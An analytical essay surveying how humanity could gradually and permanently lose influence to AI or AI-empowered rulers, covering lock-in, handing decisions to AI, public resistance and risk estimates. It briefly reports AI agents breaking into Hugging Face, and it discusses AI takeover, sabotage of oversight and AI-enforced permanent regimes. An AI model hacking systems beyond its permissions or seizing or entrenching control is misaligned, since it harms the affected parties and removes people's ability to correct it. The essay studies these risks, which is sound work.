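Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the power of every company that sells access to AI. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to worry that the supplier will cut it off. These models help less with defence, because one that is a few months behind the leader would fall further behind, as a rival company would. Anyone who wanted to run millions of copies would also need many chips, which data centre owners could refuse to rent to them.

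Investors can refuse to pay for the next data centre, so a company that constantly needs money has to keep their confidence. After raising $81.3 billion, Anthropic can go longer without new money. Investors also mostly have reason to use their influence to prevent losses. A company that came to dominate the world economy would make its shareholders very rich, so many of them might not object to its power until it threatened their own property or freedom.

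Courts can order even an unwilling company to stop. A legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Such a case could force the company to disclose what its managers knew and make future carelessness expensive. But lawsuits often take years, and a lead of the kind Cotra describes might become decisive in months.

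Employees may notice a danger before anyone else. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff warned managers about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face incident, but managers replied that tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. According to 龙, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers for what it called improper sharing of information with outside organisations, and some of their colleagues privately questioned the company's commitment to safety.

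Staff have more influence when they act together, as they did for Altman in 2023. Herbst reports that about 5,300 Anthropic founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion at the end of the first day of trading, an average of about $82 million each. Many of them could afford to resign on principle, though they have a great deal to lose if the company falls behind. Their threat to leave works only while the company needs them to do its research. If AI came to do nearly all of that research, an executive could dismiss the whole staff and keep the laboratory running.

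## When lost influence becomes a permanent catastrophe

An executive who could run a laboratory without staff, or a ruler who could control a country without police officers, would be hard to remove. But people have recovered from terrible governments many times, and a loss of influence is an existential catastrophe only if they can't recover from it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include this condition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October that traces how something could go wrong and which safeguards would have to fail. They call humanity permanently disempowered only if it has lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of getting it back.

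Evidence that people have lost influence doesn't show that they have lost the means to restore it. For example, a city that lets an AI system run its water supply has given up very little if its engineers can still work the pumps by hand and the council can end the contract.

### What each ending would require

In the mildest outcome, people live well but have no say. Kulveit and colleagues describe a booming economy in which people receive income from investments or the state, while almost all economic activity serves AI systems. Vast data centres might perform calculations that nobody understands, for purposes that don't matter to people. Kulveit and colleagues regard this relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

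This ending would be an existential catastrophe only if the AI systems also used those resources much worse than people would have. If they created a civilisation that people would have admired on reflection, humanity would have lost control but perhaps not most of the value of its future. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that an AI civilisation would probably keep growing after it had disempowered or even killed people, so anyone who thinks this outcome would be bad in the long term must believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than one run by humans.

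Lasting tyranny by a few people requires AI that works as its owners intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that such AI would pursue thoughtless or malicious goals as faithfully as good ones, and concludes that, plausibly, "no human can be trusted with that amount of power". *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that whoever controlled superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so it doesn't matter much whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first.

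That argument assumes that nobody else has comparable AI. If several countries did, they could hold one another back, as nuclear powers do now. It also assumes that the dictator would want to keep power and would use it badly. A dictator could instead retire, restore elections or spend years thinking about how to rule well. MacAskill accepts this but considers it unlikely, because people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or narcissistic. Having to answer opponents' arguments is also one of the main ways people have improved their moral views, and a dictator never has to do so.

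The worst outcome is destitution or extinction. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, so feeding everyone would be a significant expense even for a growing AI economy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even if AI systems didn't outbid people for land and energy, the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on. If few households could pay for fertiliser or spare parts for water pumps, factories would switch to more profitable products.

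Poverty on this scale could kill billions of people without causing extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in very different conditions and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction must therefore explain why nobody could adapt. A village that grows its own food might survive the end of the fertiliser trade, but not the conversion of its fields into a solar farm. So extinction would require that AI systems keep expanding until they try to use nearly all the land, and that nobody with power cares enough about people to set some aside for them.

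*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a superintelligence that expected to rule for a long time might do less harm, because it would benefit from keeping its subjects productive. Suppose people produce 100 a year if it takes half, but nothing once it has taken everything. Seizing everything yields 100 once, whereas taking half yields 150 over three years. Such a ruler might limit its own powers, as some kings did to encourage their subjects to invest. The paper also warns that designing AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more inclined to seize what it can.

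This protects people only while they produce something the ruler wants. If machines could produce 500 on the same land, the ruler would gain more by clearing people off it. The argument is therefore some reason for comfort about an early takeover, when AI would still need human workers, but very little about the late stages of gradual disempowerment.

### How the chance of recovery affects permanence

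Suppose people who have lost their influence have a 10% chance of regaining it in each decade. The share of such worlds that have still not recovered after n decades is

0.9^n

If each world has a 10% chance of recovering per decade, about 35% would still not have recovered after a century, and about 0.5% after five centuries. Several generations might live and die under a dreadful government, but almost every world would recover eventually. Lowering the chance to 1% per decade would only make recovery about ten times slower. About 37% of worlds would still not have recovered after a thousand years, and 0.7% after five thousand.

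A loss becomes permanent if the chance of recovery itself falls towards zero quickly enough. Suppose it starts at 10% and halves every decade, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The share that never recovers is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

So about 81% of these worlds would never recover, even though they began with the same chance as before. More than three quarters of those that did recover would do so within the first 20 years.

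MacAskill describes how a world government could bring about such a decline. It might at first be secure for only ten years, but it could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and use those 20 to add a further 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, people could pass the point of no return before anyone had the technology to hold power forever.

People living through the loss would find it hard to know whether it was permanent. Suppose an observer thinks the chance of recovery is equally likely to be 10% per decade or zero. After a century without recovery, she should put the probability that it is zero at about 74%, and after three centuries at about 96%. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on distinguishing a failure to recover by a certain date from proof that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims permanence therefore has to explain what would prevent every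 realistic way of recovering.

### What could close the ways back

People have regained influence in several ways, and AI could obstruct each of them.

| How people regained influence | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler died | Spain became a democracy after Franco's death in 1975 | Rulers who do not age |
| Soldiers changed sides | Many Filipino soldiers abandoned President Marcos in 1986 | Automated enforcement |
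| Workers went on strike | Strikes helped Poland's Solidarity movement win partly free elections in 1989 | Machines that do the work |
| Foreign armies intervened | The Allies ended Nazi rule in Germany in 1945 | One dominant power, or defences that no army can break |
| Younger leaders thought differently | Gorbachev allowed contested Soviet elections in 1989 | Values fixed in AI systems or in new generations |

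These changes would be most dangerous together. A dictator who did not age could still lose the support of human soldiers, and one who had an automated army but still aged would eventually die and might leave it to a gentler successor.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, shows how a regime could try to block several of these routes at once. They call a feature of society locked in if its long-run future was quite uncertain before a certain moment and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The people in power might still be able to change a locked-in feature but never want to.

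In MacAskill's summary of their method, a dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AI system to understand it and aim to enforce it. The government then lets this system direct the army and police, or builds military and police machines that obey it. It stores copies in many places so that no fire or attack can destroy them all. Later versions of the system may change as they learn, so officials periodically reload the original and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. Rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify how the other's machines worked.

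Rulers could also copy themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI system to closely imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A regime that could choose the values of new AI systems and children might not need to watch its citizens at all, because they would sincerely approve of it. A free society could make a milder version of this mistake by giving every new mind the moral views of its time. It would then lose the disagreement between young people and their elders, which is one of the ways societies improve.

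Lost skills could make recovery harder even if no ruler planned it. If nobody alive had run a court, a bank or an electricity grid without AI, people who wanted to take control back would have to learn to run them, probably with AI as their teacher, while still depending on the old system for food. But people can relearn skills from books and practice, so the loss would probably delay recovery rather than prevent it, unless those in power used the delay to entrench themselves.

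The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would make values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book, he notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries and still change their values greatly. He adds that software doesn't age but stops working properly as the things around it change, and that immortal beings could still compete, which would keep any one set of values from winning. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument needs a single AI that suddenly pulls far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

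Consulting an unchanged original is meant to prevent drift, but the original may not cover new situations. A constitution written in 2040 might give every person one vote but have no rule for someone who makes a thousand copies of her mind. The original system would have to invent an answer, and many such answers could change the regime a great deal. The plan also requires its designers to give an AI system a precise goal that it keeps forever, which nobody can yet do reliably. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in as a weak point of his own case that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

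These doubts count against lock-in lasting millions of years. They offer less reassurance about a few centuries, during which a regime could do irreversible things such as killing its opponents or using up resources. To prevent lock-in, MacAskill's book favours a long period of reflection, perhaps lasting centuries, before humanity takes any irreversible step. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to enforce that wait, and to limit competition between countries in the meantime, might itself become permanent.

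### When smaller harms combine into a collapse

A catastrophe could also become permanent without anyone entrenching themselves in power. Kasirzadeh illustrates her accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and financial systems. Fabricated news is so common that rational public debate has become almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack infrastructure.

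Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts disrupt hospitals and communications, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder for governments to restore order. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The earlier harms make the blackouts much more dangerous. Distrust of official announcements may do limited damage in a normal year, but it becomes deadly when a government has to tell 50 million people which water is safe to drink.

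Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors would never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki treat these as separate questions, and add that recovery wouldn't require recreating today's institutions or technology. Libraries, workshops and many engineers would survive the blackouts Kasirzadeh describes.

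A collapse might give people back some of their influence. Permanent tyranny depends on data centres and robot factories, which need electricity and a working industrial economy. If the grids stayed down, anyone who wanted to govern would need human farmers, clerks and soldiers again. The collapse would more plausibly become permanent if the wars killed nearly everyone, or if a small group kept its AI running while everyone else lost theirs.

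It is easy to overlook gradual disempowerment when estimating the risk from disasters like this one. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into two parts:

total risk = (chance of disaster × chance of no recovery) + chance of permanent loss without a disaster

In an invented example, if AI had a 10% chance of causing a worldwide disaster and people had an 80% chance of recovering from it, the chance of a disaster without recovery would be 2%. If there were also a 5% chance that people permanently lost their influence while everything kept running smoothly, the total risk of permanent catastrophe would be 7%, and someone who looked only for disasters would miss most of it.

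### Would it be bad to hand decisions to aligned AI?

So far the argument has mostly assumed that people would be worse off without control, but some people who work on AI safety disagree. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) uses "handoverism" to mean the belief that humanity should give ultimate control over its future to an extremely powerful AI. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this, and says the public strongly opposes it. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports handoverism, but Williams thinks his writing suggests otherwise.

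The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in detail for handing decisions to AI in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. One reason is that evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can train AI to be honest and compassionate. Another is that superintelligent AI would understand difficult questions better than people do and could answer them faster, which might matter if a new weapon appeared every week. Bentham's Bulldog would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, but thinks Claude isn't yet consistent enough for the job.

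Almost every earlier society did things that now seem monstrous, such as torturing prisoners or oppressing people for their race or religion, so it would be surprising if ours did not. If AI systems can be conscious, future governments might rule over vastly more digital minds than humans and ignore their suffering, as past governments ignored the suffering of slaves. AI rulers who thought carefully about ethics might avoid that mistake.

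Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing over power only once there is strong evidence that the AI systems are aligned, have stable preferences, reason well about philosophy and will change their minds when they find good reasons to. The systems would also have to prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising people on important decisions.

*AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?* (Parekh, 2026) describes several very different ways of handing power to AI that the blogger Scott Alexander has imagined. In one, an aligned AI becomes "President Claude" by winning an election. In another, a "Parliament of Angels", every person has an AI representative that votes as that person would after spending thousands of hours studying each issue. In a third, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. People's own values would still determine the outcome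 in the parliament, and people could vote President Claude out if elections continued, but they would have no such protection against the godlike AI.

Many people object that self-government matters even if someone else would govern better. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, and that nobody thinks the public should vote on which cancer treatments to develop. But voters can dismiss their representatives. Someone with a kind and wise master may live well, but she can't dismiss the master, so everything she has depends on the master staying kind.

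In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) objects to a future in which AI does everything essential and people enjoy the benefits. One of his examples is a friend who asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run. The friend had a world record after a couple of days of prompting. The record is real, but most of the satisfaction in setting one comes from getting good at the game. A civilisation that left its politics and science to AI might make excellent progress but miss the same kind of satisfaction.

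This objection works only if self-government has value apart from its results. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that it doesn't, and argues that even if it does, the welfare of enormous numbers of digital minds could matter more. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. That is close to the case Bales described, in which people flourish on Earth but have no say over the galaxy. Most people might accept this, since few of them have goals that involve other galaxies.

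Uncertainty about values is a more serious problem for the proposal, because its appeal depends on AI getting ethics right. Whether a handover is worth the risk depends mostly on a guess about how much better the best futures are. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future nobody deliberately steered would have less than 10% of the value of one guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views, which in turn would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future. If a successful handover were worth 100 times as much as the future we would otherwise get, and a failed one were worth nothing, handing over would have the higher expected value as long as its chance of success exceeded 1%. If success were worth only twice as much, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

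By the same reasoning, mistakes would also do more harm. According to one theory of population ethics, adding any happy life makes the world better, while according to another, the life has to be happy enough. Bentham's Bulldog points out that the best world on the first theory could be bad on the second. If the second theory is correct, an AI that settled on the first could fill galaxies with lives that make the world worse.

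People would struggle to check whether an AI had chosen correctly. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers to judge its abilities and designing tests of philosophical skill. But philosophers disagree about these questions. They could tell whether an AI argued clearly and consistently, but they couldn't verify its conclusions the way a computer can verify a mathematical proof. Since AI is already more persuasive than champion debaters, persuading people wouldn't show that it was right.

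That makes the ability to correct mistakes especially important. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that nobody should lock in today's morality, just as we wouldn't want to live by the values of ancient Egypt. He therefore wants AI rulers that keep revising their views. But these rulers would correct only the errors they recognise. If their values were slightly wrong from the start, their revisions might make matters worse, and people would need a way to overrule them.

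A handover that people could reverse in practice wouldn't count as permanent disempowerment under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition. But keeping it reversible would be hard. After 50 years of excellent government by AI, few people would know how to govern, and anyone who proposed taking power back would seem to be proposing worse hospitals and courts. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people are unlikely to keep control in the very long run anyway, because AI will be so much more capable, and that the choice is therefore what kind of AI to hand control to.

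Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reaches a similar conclusion with much less enthusiasm. He considers a handover deeply undesirable, but thinks the proposed alternatives are worse or too unstable to last. The only less bad option he knows of is not building superintelligence. Parekh thinks that over the next decade, power is more likely to pass to a few laboratories and governments than to AI.

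If humanity can safely postpone the decision, it loses very little by waiting, even on Bentham's Bulldog's assumptions. A civilisation that could last a billion years would give up one ten-millionth of that time by thinking for another century. The greater danger is that competition or a power grab might settle the matter before people have finished thinking.

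## How likely this is, and whether people would stop it in time

Competition can decide the outcome only if people let it, and people who are losing their jobs or political influence often fight back. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks writers on gradual disempowerment have largely overlooked this resistance. In his August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that hardly anyone opposes the slide towards catastrophe in either Kasirzadeh's scenario or that of Kulveit and colleagues.

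### Would people fight back?

Both scenarios rely on feedback that makes matters worse. When insurers automate, for example, their higher profits pay for lobbying, which leads to more automation. Jedlička points out that societies also produce feedback that slows change. Mass layoffs could anger voters, who might elect a government that taxes automation, and the tax would reduce the next round of layoffs. A forecast that leaves out such reactions will show a much smoother decline than is likely.

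Expectations can also change what happens. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Predictions that machines will soon push people aside could have the opposite effect, because people who believe them may act to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development of AI, which could happen before the feared technology exists.

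Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, but not that their resistance succeeds. English textile workers known as Luddites broke the machines that were replacing them in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and mill owners kept their looms. Hollywood's screenwriters were more successful in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios couldn't make new shows without writers, so the strike also supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that people have influence while others need their work.

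AI might provoke better-organised resistance than earlier machines did, because many of the people it threatens are skilled professionals. Reactions would also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks job losses may cause less conflict in the European Union than in the United States, because the EU has stronger workers' rights and social security. But some people would mobilise in favour of AI. Employees of AI companies and their suppliers would want to protect their jobs, and people attached to AI companions might not want those companions restricted.

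Resistance could speed up the loss of political freedom. Duvenaud told Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of people had no work, many would become full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay them more would be their only way to get richer. A state that let all of them protest as freely as people do today might collapse, so he expects governments to restrict protest. Governments would also have less to lose from such restrictions, since they would no longer need people to travel freely to work.

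Jedlička concedes much of this. A government that suppressed an uprising might emerge stronger, which could delay change for decades or permanently set a society's path. Disempowerment could also continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and AI systems might attempt a takeover regardless of what the public did. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but much less reason to expect that people would keep control.

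### Can people fix the problems as they appear?

Davidson is more hopeful because the process would be slow. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he notes that by the time a takeover or coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will be working to make it succeed. But if people lost influence gradually, they could watch the problem develop, understand it much better than anyone can now, and use AI to help, unless it was sabotaging them. He concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

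Several people who replied to his post questioned whether seeing the problem would be enough to stop it. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Each leader who accepted would gain a short-term advantage and pressure the others to accept too. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair division.

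Davidson himself gave a reason why an agreement could fail. If two countries want to limit their use of AI, and each wants its own AI to check the other's, each AI would have to inspect all the other country's training data and code. Neither country would allow this, because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets to the other country. Neither country can know that the other's AI is trustworthy until it has inspected that AI, so the agreement never starts. The countries could perhaps use an inspector they had built together, though they would have to trust each other enough to build it.

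Another reader asked why truthful AI advisers would save leaders who regularly appoint bad human advisers and listen to them. Duvenaud similarly told 80,000 Hours that people can see a problem and still be unable to stop it. His examples were companies, which everyone can watch grow more bureaucratic, and the First World War, which many people could see coming. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that helped them organise really effective protests. Officials might use the full version and leave everyone else with a restricted one.

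One reader of Davidson's post was more optimistic, arguing that people could win an argument without outspending AI. If groups on the side of humans paid for 1% of what AI wrote and their opponents paid for 99%, both might produce equally engaging work, because there is a limit to how engaging anything can be. The public could then choose the side it found more appealing. This works only if people see both sides, which would depend on whoever ran their feeds and assistants.

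### Why governments might react too late

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo argues that governments would fail to act in time because they tend to deal with visible crises and neglect slower problems. AI systems that compete for attention would make this worse by promoting whatever is most alarming that day. Governments would keep moving money and staff to emergencies, and the experts who could have prevented the next one would leave.

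A simple formula represents the resulting loss of human capacity:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09)

C is people's capacity to question and change what AI recommends, and D is the share of decisions they have delegated to it. The 0.09 applies only when they leave their capacity unused. If they delegate everything, C falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. In the paper's main case, people can no longer realistically rebuild their capacity after 15 to 20 years. With other plausible rates of loss, they reach that point after anywhere from 8 to 50 years.

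Whether people could respond in time depends heavily on how fast they lose capacity. Suppose a government delegates everything, the public takes five years to notice the harm, and a new law takes another four. When the law took effect, people would have 19% of their original capacity left at the paper's main rates, or 63% at its slowest rates, which total 5% a year.

But nothing in the formula can make C rise, so even training new officials could at best keep it the same. Sahoo reports a point of no return at every rate tested and takes this as a sign that the result is robust. However, the result follows largely from the assumption that lost capacity never returns, which is the kind of one-way reasoning Jedlička criticises. Sahoo acknowledges that the smooth equations can't represent revolutions or sudden changes of government.

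The historical evidence is weak too. Sahoo calculates that American federal spending on prevention fell by 39% after inflation between 2007 and 2024, from $150 billion to $92 billion, and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo also describes this as a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The cuts mostly came before modern AI, so they could show that governments neglect prevention, but not how fast delegating to AI would weaken governments.

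Sahoo's warning about complaints procedures is more persuasive. An office that registers every objection to an AI system's decisions may reassure the public even if almost no objection succeeds. People might then accept more delegation than they would have without the office. To tell whether they still had any influence, they would need to know how many decisions the office had changed.

Experts might also overlook the danger because each assumes that something outside their own field will prevent it. Kulveit compares this to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another shell, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. For example, an economist might assume that the state will share out the wealth from AI, while a political scientist assumes that well-informed voters will control the state and a media scholar assumes that the market will keep voters well informed. Kulveit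 also thinks people "flinch" from the subject because their careers and funding depend on other ideas about AI risk.

Readers offered him a simpler explanation. One, who had read the summary, thought the scenario unlikely because he expected AI to advance faster and power to become more concentrated, and because people sometimes act against their immediate incentives. Others wanted a detailed story of how events might unfold. Their objections are fair, because relying on another institution isn't a mistake if that institution will do its job. The economist would be wrong only if the state stopped serving people at the same time as the economy did.

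Two other comments bear on Davidson's hope that people will have time. One reader warned that "gradual" sounds like many decades, but the whole process might take a few months to a few years. Another mentioned Belarus, where large crowds protested as soon as President Lukashenko claimed to have won the 2020 election, but he stayed in power because the security forces obeyed him.

### What the data-centre votes show

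American voters have recently succeeded in resisting one part of the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, local ballots in 10 states included 41 measures on data centres, and voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Urbana and several other communities there banned data centres outright, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts.

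Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a halt to new data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions, as Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Even before the election, opposition to the centres had disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest companies and led President Trump to defend the industry, Levy (2026) wrote in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*.

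All this is evidence against a passive public, but most voters weren't trying to keep human control over AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also cites local control, so some voters did want more say over what happened in their town. A company could still meet most of the objections and run the same AI by building its own power plant, reducing the noise and using less water.

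The votes also apply only in the places that held them, and the United States has more than 19,000 municipalities. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so 40 wins out of 41 overstates opposition across the country. An October poll found that 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres, which suggests broad opposition there. But such a ban would not close the more than 200 data centres already operating in the state.

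City limits on data centres are weaker than a state ban or a national moratorium, as Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* points out. They can also be challenged in court. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a measure passed by two to one earlier in the year, but business groups challenged it, and a huge data centre for Oracle and OpenAI was already under construction. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, one commenter doubted that even a national majority could reliably make a company switch off a data centre. Another replied that a large enough majority could get Congress to pass a law if people cared enough.

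Data centres are unusually easy to oppose because neighbours can see and hear them, and a builder needs permission before work starts. When a ministry lets AI draft its decisions, opponents have no building site to picket and usually nothing to vote on. The American voters also still had jobs, money and officials who would carry out the result. Their success shows that people will use their influence while they have it, but not what they could do after losing most of it.

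### What the estimates measure

Davidson guesses in his notes that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This guess covers only the version in which every human loses power even though AI is aligned. If most people slowly lost their influence while the owners of AI kept theirs, he would count it as power concentration. If everyone lost control to AI that was somewhat misaligned but not seeking power, the cause would still be misalignment. The versions of gradual disempowerment he finds most convincing therefore fall within the two categories he considers ten times more likely.

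One of the paper's authors replied that Davidson had set too high a standard, because a danger only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson agreed and qualified his text. That lower standard is enough for deciding whether to study the problem, but calling gradual disempowerment the main danger requires comparing it with other dangers.

Some people rank it higher. In another online discussion, a commenter put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy at about 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10%, assuming that developers use safeguards to control it. The 40% includes power concentration, which Davidson counts separately, so the two may disagree much less about what will happen than their seemingly opposite rankings suggest.

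Duvenaud gives the highest figure. He told Wiblin there was a 70% to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the loss of almost everything he values. He did not divide this figure between sudden and gradual routes when Wiblin asked him to. He said it would be only 5% or 10% if he valued a future in which thriving, competing beings had replaced humans. His forecast of events is the same in both cases, so most of the difference comes from what he counts as a disaster.

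Surveys haven't settled how this risk ranks against others either. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the most common story of an existential disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI, though some interviewees emphasised extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment and the collapse of institutions. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the top misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slowly accumulating harms. Another considered corporations' unethical use of AI the most pressing risk. These are selected comments, so they can't show how many experts agree.

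The closest to a direct comparison is an older survey in which AI safety and governance researchers supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each scenario was to be responsible. On average, they gave 16% to a single superintelligence that takes over, 16% to Christiano's "bang" and 18% to his "whimper", which resembles gradual disempowerment. They gave 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to other causes. The whimper was slightly more likely than either takeover scenario, but much less likely than the two combined.

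In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question combined the two outcomes and didn't cover how quickly either would happen. Commenters on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* noted that the attendees came largely from one intellectual community, and that widely read memos had urged them to prioritise AI-enabled human takeovers. One organiser accepted the first point but thought the memos had less effect than the commenter implied.

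*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of a much broader group of 272 experts. They gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities. That category includes harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and system failures, but power centralisation is a separate risk. On MIT's page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert calls power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. However, catastrophic harm by 2030 may not be permanent, and a slow loss of influence might do most of its damage after that date.

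### Why the ranking depends on alignment

Many estimates apply only if something else happens first, and leaving out that condition can make a danger look twice as large. For example, the 23% estimate for rule by fewer than 25 people assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. If the chance of both were 48%, the overall risk would be about 11%. That figure would still include coups, so it isn't an estimate of gradual disempowerment alone.

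The condition about alignment also affects which danger is larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving, and that an AI takeover then has a 50% chance of happening if alignment fails and no chance if alignment succeeds.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Overall chance that fewer than 25 people take control | Overall chance of an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
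| 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 60% | 11% | 16% |
| 80% | 15% | 8% |

The two risks are equal when alignment has about a 68% chance of succeeding. Two researchers who agree on the 23% and the 50% could therefore still disagree about which risk is larger, because one expects alignment to be easier. In this example, progress on alignment would reduce the total risk but increase the risk from powerful people.

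A sudden AI takeover could prevent gradual disempowerment from running its course. Replying to a reader of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors said he could picture serious disempowerment "conditional on no takeover". Mowshowitz also expects that other disasters could come earlier and faster, and sees gradual disempowerment as a major problem if humanity survives them. For example, if an early takeover had a 30% chance, and gradual disempowerment had a 40% chance if no takeover happened, the overall chance of gradual disempowerment would be 28%. Preventing takeovers would raise that to 40%, just as more people die of cancer when fewer die young of heart disease.

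### How gradual loss and sudden seizure combine

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment, perhaps until much of the military is automated, followed by a coup or some other fast loss of power. By then, people would have weaker ties to the state and understand less of what was happening. A president who wanted to seize power would need fewer soldiers to agree, and a misaligned AI system would already be running much of what it would otherwise have to seize.

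A seizure of power can also complete a process that began gradually. Suppose that over 15 years a government automates its police, its tax office and half its army, and most citizens come to depend on its payments. Voters could still reverse all this at the next election, but the leader cancels it and uses the machines to enforce the decision. The coup takes one night, but it succeeds because of those earlier changes, and it could remove people's last chance to correct them.

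Sienicki and Sienicki add that a disaster can speed up disempowerment. After a cyberattack on the banks, for example, a government might hand the payments system to AI because nobody else could restore it quickly, and never take it back. They also note that dependence on AI can make a society more vulnerable to disasters. A country whose engineers no longer know how to run the grid by hand would suffer more from the next attack.

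How much the economy depends on people matters even if misaligned AI is the direct cause of a catastrophe. A commenter on Davidson's notes said that if people remained indispensable to the economy, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. If that is right, each job that AI takes over makes a later alignment failure more dangerous.

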